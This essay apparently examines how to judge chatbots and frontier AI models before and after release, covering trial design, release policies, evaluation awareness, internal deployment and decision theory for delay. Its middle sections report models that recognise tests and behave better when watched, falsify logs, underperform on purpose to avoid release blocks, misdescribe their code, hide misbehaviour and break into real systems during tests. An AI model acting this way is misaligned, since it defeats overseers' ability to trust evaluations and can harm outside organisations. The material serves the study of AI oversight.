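A trial of the net effect would recruit people who want support and seldom use a chatbot. It would invite a random half to use an ordinary chatbot without special supervision, and leave the rest to their usual sources of help. After a year, it would compare everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone else on symptoms, time with friends, hospital visits and self-harm.

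Such a trial gets harder as chatbots spread, because people in the comparison group can use one too. Suppose using a chatbot lowers depression scores by one point on the 27-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of about six. If everyone invited used it and nobody else did, the trial would need about 570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 80% of the invited group and 50% of the comparison group used it, the average difference would shrink to 0.3 points. The trial would then need about 6,300 people in each group, which would still make it only a little larger than the Kenyan trial.

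Suicide is so rare that detecting a 10% change in deaths would take a trial with about 17 million people in each group for a year. Only the chatbot companies could run a trial that large. They already give different versions of their chatbots to random groups of users, so they could follow consenting users for months and measure their health instead of their approval. That would show which version does less harm, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

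The results would also have to arrive while the product still existed. The Oxford study, the MIT experiment and the Kenyan trial all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT before the Kenyan results appeared. Penda built its tool so that it could switch to another model. Random assignment could continue through each switch, and researchers could compare officers on the new model with officers still on the old one.

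## The release of frontier AI models

A drug's maker has usually observed patients taking it before it goes on sale. The developer of a frontier model has much less evidence of its effects, because hardly anyone outside the company has used the model before release. The developer relies mainly on tests of the model itself, and many models can now recognise those tests.

### How developers decide

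The leading developers have published policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each ability requires. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien explains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all tie their decisions to test results.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as answer questions about dangerous biological agents, find weaknesses in software or copy itself to other computers. Behavioural tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it resists being shut down or tells users what they want to hear. Evaluators also pose as malicious users and try to get around the model's refusals. Only uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't. Some participants plan a harmful task with the model's help, and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine. O'Brien notes that developers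 struggle to fit an uplift study in before release.

The developer then writes a report on the results and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a result is worrying, the developer can still release the model to everyone with stronger safeguards, restrict it to chosen customers, or keep it for its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when outsiders get access.

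### What the scores leave out

A capability test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. Once a model gets nearly everything right, evaluators know it has at least the tested ability, but not how much more it can do. O'Brien reports that frontier models increasingly score this high.

Average scores also hide inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026, with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question. Inconsistency matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

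Long tasks take a lot of human labor to score. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this length at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of 27 hours would take 4,050 hours, or about two years for one full-time employee. Even that estimate covers only tasks with answers that are easy to check. An expert has to read a research plan to judge it, and experts disagree.

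Evaluators save money by having models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that the errors from these steps multiply. If badly written tasks lose 30% of what the evaluators wanted to measure, unrealistic users lose 20% of the rest, and poor grading loses 25% of what is left, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. These percentages are hypothetical, and real errors may not be independent, but Caban cites a study that found faulty tasks in seven of ten popular tests of agents. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

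### Models that recognise tests

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by an evaluator, dates the first spontaneous signs of evaluation awareness to Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025. In 1% or 2% of cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation could be a test. Needham and colleagues then measured how well models recognize tests when asked directly. According to The Decoder, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

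OpenAI and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, reported in March 2026 on how the habit had developed in OpenAI's o3 model during a stage of training that rewarded it for doing tasks well. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage. (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) The training had included no alignment tests, so o3 had not simply memorised them. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of replies. The models and measures differed, but a gap this wide suggests that tests look unusual to the models.

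OpenAI gave o3 further training before releasing it, including training meant to improve its alignment. This table compares two tests before and after.

| Test | Reasoned about graders or oversight | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| Failing on purpose when a high score would block its release | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

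The apparent success in the log results may only mean that o3 learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders, and OpenAI was still trying to work out how to tell whether this had happened.

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, shows why counting such remarks is unreliable. O'Brien reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only the disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a later Anthropic model, Mythos, that adjusted its behaviour in tests without any trace in its written reasoning. Researchers detected this by examining activity inside the model.

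A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves half the time when it does not recognise a test. If it never recognises one, its chance of passing ten tests in a row is one in 1,024, so ten passes would be strong evidence of safety. If it instead recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, it passes each test with probability 0.9 and all ten with probability 0.35. Evaluators would then need 66 tests to bring the chance of a false pass below one in 1,024. This figure assumes that the model recognises each test independently. If all the tests share a feature that reveals them as tests, running more of them provides no further evidence of safety.

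Several experiments have checked whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added to the reasoning of 17 models a statement that a test was under way. The share of safe replies rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% in one model, QwQ-32B.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried something similar in November with two more recent Claude models, using a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often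 as the next best model, which might have been mistaken for a large improvement in honesty. Some of its cheating was also easy to miss. The automatic grader seemed to have flagged honest runs by mistake, until peralice found that the model's description of its solution did not match its code.

The bias can also make models look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correctly telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning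 it would normally heed. Models' beliefs about a test's purpose could also explain the large effect that Fan and colleagues found, if their inserted statement led models to guess that the test was about safety.

So an evaluator who knows only that a model recognises tests cannot tell which way to correct the score. In its June review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if future models behaved much better, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported a case in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Good results could therefore count against a model as well as bad ones, but evaluators can also examine how the improvement came about. If a developer has penalised a model for incriminating reasoning, it may have taught the model to hide that reasoning, and METR welcomed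 OpenAI's decision not to apply such penalties.

Anthropic has tried to make its models less aware that they are being tested by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and then measured misbehaviour again. In one of the company's reports, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the altered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. That is moderately reassuring, though some awareness may have survived.

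OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI accepts that each method falls short. The combination is still better than any one method, because a model that recognises a fixed test may not detect a monitor reading its ordinary work.

### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

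In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that it could. In a small uplift study, people with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average for a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. With so few participants, the true effect could have been much smaller or larger. Anthropic added filters to block help with such weapons and tightened security to make the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, harder to steal.

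Anthropic treated a model that might be dangerous as if it were. This was nearly the reverse of the FDA's emergency standard for COVID-19 drugs, which allowed the use of a product that "may be effective". The choice was fairly easy because the precaution had small drawbacks and Anthropic could loosen the filters later. The filters wrongly blocked some questions from biologists, but users could still use the model for almost everything else.

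Filters are less useful when attackers and defenders make much the same requests, as they do when looking for flaws in software. It therefore made sense for Anthropic to select the users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding such flaws, instead of relying on filters. In April 2026 it decided not to release the model to the public and gave access to several dozen organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

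Restricted release gives developers some evidence about a model in use, but the users are unusual. A bank's security team has training, supervision and good reasons not to misuse the model. If a few dozen such organisations report no trouble, the developer has learned little about what millions of unvetted users would do. The early insulin and lobotomy reports had a similar selection bias. Organisations outside the chosen group also had to wait for access, and a small hospital with old software may have needed the help more than a bank did.

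OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned October 2026 release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Astra's scores were bad, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o had scored well enough to outweigh testers' doubts.

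Bad test results are usually more convincing than good ones, because a model that recognises a test would be expected to behave well. But Hsu and Arnesen found that their six models did worse in tests than in use, so OpenAI may have withheld a model that would have behaved acceptably. That mistake would have done little harm, because users still had the earlier models and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

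### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also slowed down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported for Axios that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

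The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delays would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the six-week postponement puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so they recover most of the lost time. The 14-day wait matters more because it would apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

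These forecasts are very uncertain, and they estimate only how much later dangerous models would arrive. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve security. If the improved security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous models arrive only two days later. The forecast is a stronger objection to the hope that such delays will give evaluators time to catch up, because nobody can learn much about a model's slow effects in two extra days.

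A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, and outsiders have no way to check this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI progress but not stopping it. Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would give up great benefits in medicine and science. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so favours pausing AI research soon while governments negotiate an international agreement. They disagree most about how close researchers are to building very capable models safely. Amodei believes it can be done with the right choices, while Lifland doubts that another year or two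 would be enough, even with AI doing much of the safety research.

### When tests reach the outside world

Delaying a release to run more tests can also be risky, because the tests themselves can harm people. In 2026, several tests harmed, or could have harmed, people who were not involved in them.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no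 attempt at concealment. Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In this case, the models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse than they should have. Developers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. As models encounter more tests that imitate ordinary work, they may become more likely to mistake ordinary work for a test.

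Evaluators cannot easily remove both problems at once. They can make a test harder to recognise by adding working websites, real software and plausible strangers, but each addition makes it more likely that a mistake will let the model reach something real. A sealed environment is safer, but the model is more likely to recognise it as a test.

Testing only the finished model also starts too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught an incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An agent that can act over the internet can expose outsiders to risk the first time someone runs it, though developers used to treat release as the start of exposure.

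In September OpenAI published more cases of troubling behaviour from its own testing. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, quotes the company's view that the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Such disclosures are useful, but a company that looks harder for problems and reports more of them will appear to have worse models than one that doesn't look.

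### Keeping models internal

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models far more capable than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

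The proposal has clear advantages. A company can screen a few thousand employees, watch what the model does and switch it off without disrupting any customer's business. Outsiders can't use the model to plan an attack. The public can also benefit from a model it can't use. Mills says an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Other people can check a proof without trusting the model that found it. Medical advice and most software are much harder to check, so this approach works for only some of what people want from AI.

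An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Restricting access mainly prevents misuse by outsiders and does little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model may be most dangerous on the developer's own network. Apollo Research describes how a misaligned model could secretly run copies of itself inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor. Staff also use the strongest models for AI research, so a fault in one model could affect the next.

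Internal use also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A few thousand employees would be less likely than the public to include a teenager in distress or someone sliding into a delusion, and they have reasons to think well of the product. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, so a company may not always act on what it finds in private.

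Limiting a model to internal use does much to prevent misuse by strangers, but doubts about whether anyone can control the model apply to running it at all. OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that society learns to live with AI by using it. In 2019 it feared that people would use GPT-2, an early language model, to mass-produce false news, so it released the model in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and released the largest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see the benefits and harms for themselves,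 adapt the economy and write rules.

Gradual release has an advantage over secrecy when models improve quickly. METR estimated in November that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. If developers kept their models internal for a year and then released the newest, schools, courts and security teams would face the whole increase at once. Releases every few months would let them adapt in steps and correct some of their mistakes along the way.

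The same pace also limits what anyone can learn. By the end of a year-long study of a model's users, findings about loneliness or learning might still apply, but findings about what criminals can do with AI would probably be out of date. Similarly, the nine months without serious misuse of GPT-2 were reassuring about that model, but they were weak evidence about later models, because GPT-2 wrote rambling prose and the later ones could break into computers.

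A developer can also release a model to a small share of its users first. Suppose a new model obviously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer first gives it to 1% of 800 million users. About 80 people would be harmed in the first week, compared with 8,000 if everyone had the model. If the developer noticed the pattern and withdrew the model, nearly all of the other users would be spared. This works for harms that are frequent, quick and easy to recognise, and only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it has published the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it can't recall the copies.

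A trial release is less likely to reveal the risk of rare disasters. If only ten people among the 800 million would use a model to attempt mass murder, there is a 90% chance that none of them is in the first 1%. The trial would probably go well, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the danger that led Anthropic to add its filters in 2025.

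## Deciding whether to adopt now, wait or adopt in part

A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing gives up a month of benefit to try to learn something useful. A regulator that asks for one more drug trial makes the same trade. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on what they could learn and whether they could undo a mistake.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the value of delaying development of wild land, which people can develop later but can't restore. The same reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose a new treatment has a 0.6 chance of doing 10 units of good and a 0.4 chance of doing 12 units of harm, and adopting it can't be undone. Adopting it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units on average, which is better than never adopting it. But if research could first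 reveal whether the treatment is good or harmful, people would adopt it only if it were good. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 4.8 units, the average harm it avoids.

The comparison changes if people can withdraw a harmful treatment in time to limit the damage to 3 units.

| | Adopting now | Waiting to learn, before its cost | Waiting wins if it costs less than |
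|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the treatment | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Withdrawal limits the harm to 3 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.2 |

Psychiatrists had a strong reason to wait for better evidence before performing lobotomies, because the operation could not be undone. OpenAI had less reason to delay its flattering version of GPT-4o, which it could withdraw within days.

Suppose the 10 units of good would arrive evenly over ten years, after which something better replaces the treatment. Each year of waiting then loses an average of 0.6 units of good. Waiting for the answer is worthwhile for up to eight years if adoption cannot be reversed, but for only two years if withdrawal limits the harm.

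If nobody learns anything during the wait, adopting the treatment afterwards is still worth only 1.2, minus what is lost by waiting, so adopting at once would have been better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about a firm that can postpone building a factory. The option to postpone is valuable only because the firm expects to learn about future prices. Fisher also admits to a common mistake among analysts, replacing an uncertain benefit with its average. An analyst who did this here would value the treatment at 1.2 and approve it, without noticing that keeping the choice open could be worth up to 4.8 more.

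Irreversible decisions can still be right, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. If the chance of harm were 0.05 instead of 0.4, waiting would avoid an average harm of only 0.6, which is less than the loss from a single year's delay.

Fisher and Hanemann also point out that the case for waiting depends on where the information comes from. A botanist can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, so the study is a reason to wait. But an oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, which is a reason to drill a few wells. AI developers need both kinds of information. They can find out how well a model can hack before releasing it, but they can learn how a year of use affects lonely people only if some of them use it for a year.

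When the only way to learn an intervention's effects is to use it, a small start can be much better than either full adoption or none. Suppose doctors give the treatment to a tenth of patients, learn whether it works, and extend it only if it does. If it is harmful, the loss is 1.2 units instead of 12. The plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.52, minus whatever the other patients lose by waiting. This depends on a tenth of patients being enough to show whether the treatment is harmful, which they probably would not be for a harm as rare as an attempted mass murder.

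Real tests also give wrong results. An unsafe model that detects most tests can have a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, as calculated earlier. If a harmful treatment had the same chance of passing its tests, and a good one always passed, waiting for the results would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.35 × 12, or 4.32. Waiting would then be better only if the delay lost less than 3.12 in value. Unreliable tests therefore weaken the case for delay, even though they also give more reason to worry about the intervention.

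### Adopting in part

These calculations require probabilities, which people often don't have. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, the economist Manski (2007) uses a method that needs only a range of possible results. Regret is the difference between the best result people could have achieved with full knowledge and the result they get. The method chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

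Suppose the old treatment cures a proportion *a* of patients, and the new one cures some proportion between *L* and *U*, with *a* somewhere between them. Doctors give the new treatment to a share *s* of patients. If it turns out as good as possible, they should have given it to everyone, and the regret is (1 − *s*)(*U* − *a*). If it turns out as bad as possible, they should have given it to nobody, and the regret is *s*(*a* − *L*). Raising *s* reduces the regret from wrongly withholding the treatment and increases the regret from wrongly adopting it, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when

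*s* = (*U* − *a*)/(*U* − *L*).

If the old treatment cures 60% of patients and the new one cures between 40% and 90%, the share of patients who get the new treatment is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 60%. The table shows how many fewer patients out of 1,000 would be cured than under the best choice.

| Share given the new treatment | Cures lost if it cures 40% | Cures lost if it cures 90% |
|---|---|---|
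| Nobody | 0 | 300 |
| 60% | 120 | 120 |
| Everyone | 200 | 0 |

Splitting the patients reduces the largest possible loss from 200 cures to 120. It also creates a comparison group if doctors choose at random who gets which treatment. Doctors can recalculate the share for the next patients as results come in. The share rises to 86% if a trial narrows the range to between 55% and 90%, and falls to 20% if the trial narrows it to between 40% and 65%. Once the whole range lies above or below 60%, every patient gets the better treatment.

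Manski wants the FDA to let companies sell a limited quantity of a new drug while its trials are still running, and to change the limit as evidence comes in. The trials would last long enough to measure the outcomes patients care about, which would reduce the use of surrogates. At present the agency approves or rejects a drug outright, and a wrong rejection is often permanent because nobody collects further data on an unused drug. Limited sales would also give companies some income during the longer trials, though Manski leaves open how the change would affect their willingness to develop drugs.

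*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) applies the same approach to a wider question about science. Researchers often pick one theory among several that fit the data, perhaps because it is the simplest, and then give policymakers a single exact prediction. Manski sees no reason to think this leads to good decisions. Researchers could instead report the whole range of predictions, and policymakers could act on it without deciding which theory is true.

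Splitting patients between the two treatments can mean fewer cures on average. If every cure rate between 40% and 90% were equally likely, the new treatment would cure 65% of patients on average, and giving it to all 1,000 would produce 50 extra cures. Giving it to 60% of them would produce only 30. Someone who trusts those probabilities should therefore give everyone the new treatment, while splitting is a kind of insurance against the probabilities being wrong.

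The formula also gives odd results when people know very little about a treatment. If the treatment might cure anywhere from nobody to everybody, *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* gives the share of people who should receive it as 1 − *a*, which is 40% in this example.

The 2024 paper adds that a planner who also dislikes inequality between patients would treat an even larger share of them. Doctors know that most untested substances cure nothing, but the formula cannot take that kind of knowledge into account. It gives sensible answers only if earlier evidence has narrowed the range of possible effects.

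Laws and customs that require equal treatment may also prevent a planner from splitting similar patients between treatments, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out. In the example, a planner who must treat everyone alike should choose the new treatment and accept a possible loss of 200 cures.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes halving the number of people treated halves the harm. This is false when harm spreads beyond the people treated, as when an inoculated person starts an epidemic. Suppose the new treatment, if it is bad, cuts everyone's cure rate to 40% as soon as a few people have it. Wrongly adopting it could then lose 200 cures whether doctors treat 1% of patients or all of them, so splitting no longer limits the harm. If the bad case cut everyone's cure rate to 10%, treating any share of patients could lose 500 cures. Withholding the treatment from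 everyone could lose only 300, so treating nobody would give the smallest regret.

Offering an AI model to fewer people reduces some harms much more than others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, offering it to half as many people roughly halves the damage. But if ten people among 800 million would use a model to attempt mass murder, offering it to a random half of the 800 million would still have a 99.9% chance of reaching at least one of the ten.

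### How much proof to demand

Regulators usually set the same limit on the false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, whether the drug treats cancer or hay fever. The limit is often 2.5%. The financial economist Andrew Lo and colleagues argue that the accepted rate should rise with the severity of the disease. Patients with a fatal, untreatable cancer lose relatively little by taking a useless drug and may lose years of life if regulators reject a good one. When the illness is mild, patients have less to gain from a new drug and more reason to worry about side effects.

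A trial with a false-positive rate of 2.5% might have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. If the regulator accepts a false-positive rate of 20% instead, that chance rises to 97.5%. Among 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones, the regulator would approve 17.5 more of each. The higher rate is better if missing a good drug does more harm than approving a useless one.

The next table shows the rates that minimise total harm in a trial of this size, if half of all tested drugs work.

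| Relative harm of the two mistakes | Best false-positive rate | Good drugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a good drug is ten times worse | 28% | 1.3% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| Approving a useless drug is ten times worse | 1.3% | 28% |

Manski finds no good reason to fix one error rate and then try to reduce the other. An error rate measures how often a mistake happens, but not how much harm it does.

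The argument for accepting weaker evidence when a disease is fatal is sound, but these drugs can still do harm. Hydroxychloroquine was probably slightly harmful to COVID-19 patients, and high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant sometimes killed women with breast cancer. Approval also makes it harder to recruit patients for later trials. The argument is weaker when most candidate drugs fail. If only one in five works, the looser standard lets through four more useless drugs for every effective one it keeps from being rejected.

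A larger trial can reduce both errors. With twice as many patients, the trial in the example could keep its 2.5% limit and miss only about 2% of good drugs. Looser limits therefore make most sense when there are too few patients or too little time for a larger trial. They do not correct bias. The promoters of lobotomy already demanded too little proof because their patients were so ill. No statistical threshold would have excluded results that came from selecting the patients and judging them generously.

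### The precautionary principle

Many people think lawmakers should treat possible disasters differently from ordinary risks. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version of this precautionary principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to dispute, since people insure their houses without being certain of a fire. Stronger versions forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its promoters have shown that it is safe.

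The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Banning a drug might kill patients the drug would have saved, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the drug. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice the risks of new things more easily than the risks they already live with. For example, the 40% limit on oxygen for premature babies was a precaution against blindness, but it very probably caused deaths.

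One way to make the principle precise is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. This avoids the contradiction, but *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that in the kind of problem Manski studies, a planner who follows this rule keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. The planner then has no reason to run a trial, because no result could change the decision.

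The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the best reply to Sunstein. He limits the worst-case rule to situations where people can't assign reliable probabilities, would gain little by taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable result if they took it. The worst outcomes must also be realistic, so that nobody can block a vaccine just by imagining a disaster.

With these limits, the principle no longer forbids everything. It would not have justified withholding streptomycin, because patients in serious danger stood to gain a great deal from the drug. It better supports a developer's refusal to publish the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The developer could provide most of the same benefits by running the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anthropic's filters on Claude Opus 4 had a similar justification, since they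 barely affected most users.

Gardiner's conditions do little to settle a decision when the stakes are enormous on both sides. Opponents of superintelligence say it could kill everyone. Its supporters say it could cure most diseases, so they would not accept that people have little to gain by taking the risk, as the conditions require.

### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

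The simplest version of the model has the same form as Bernoulli's break-even risk for smallpox inoculation. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect 1,400. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is

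*x* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.971, or about 97%.

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. In practice people could wait while researchers made the technology safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch and 0.07% afterwards, and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year. Let *p* be the risk today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *g* the yearly reduction in risk. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay in years is

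*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, that level is 19%. Another year of waiting would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of people would die during the year, and a launch would probably have saved most of them.

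| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, as in the earlier example where waiting brought no learning. Fast progress also keeps the delay short because the danger soon passes. Delays are longest when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high.

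The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the break-even risk with no safety progress falls from 97% to 44%, and the best delay with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. Many of the delays also lengthen when Bostrom accounts for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

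In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can also test the system during the pause, so the best plan is to launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad, rather than fix a date in advance.

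The tests in Bostrom's model are crude, but their results reflect a system's actual risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, researchers would learn much less from the pause than Bostrom assumes. They might still make the system safer, but they would find it harder to know when they had succeeded.

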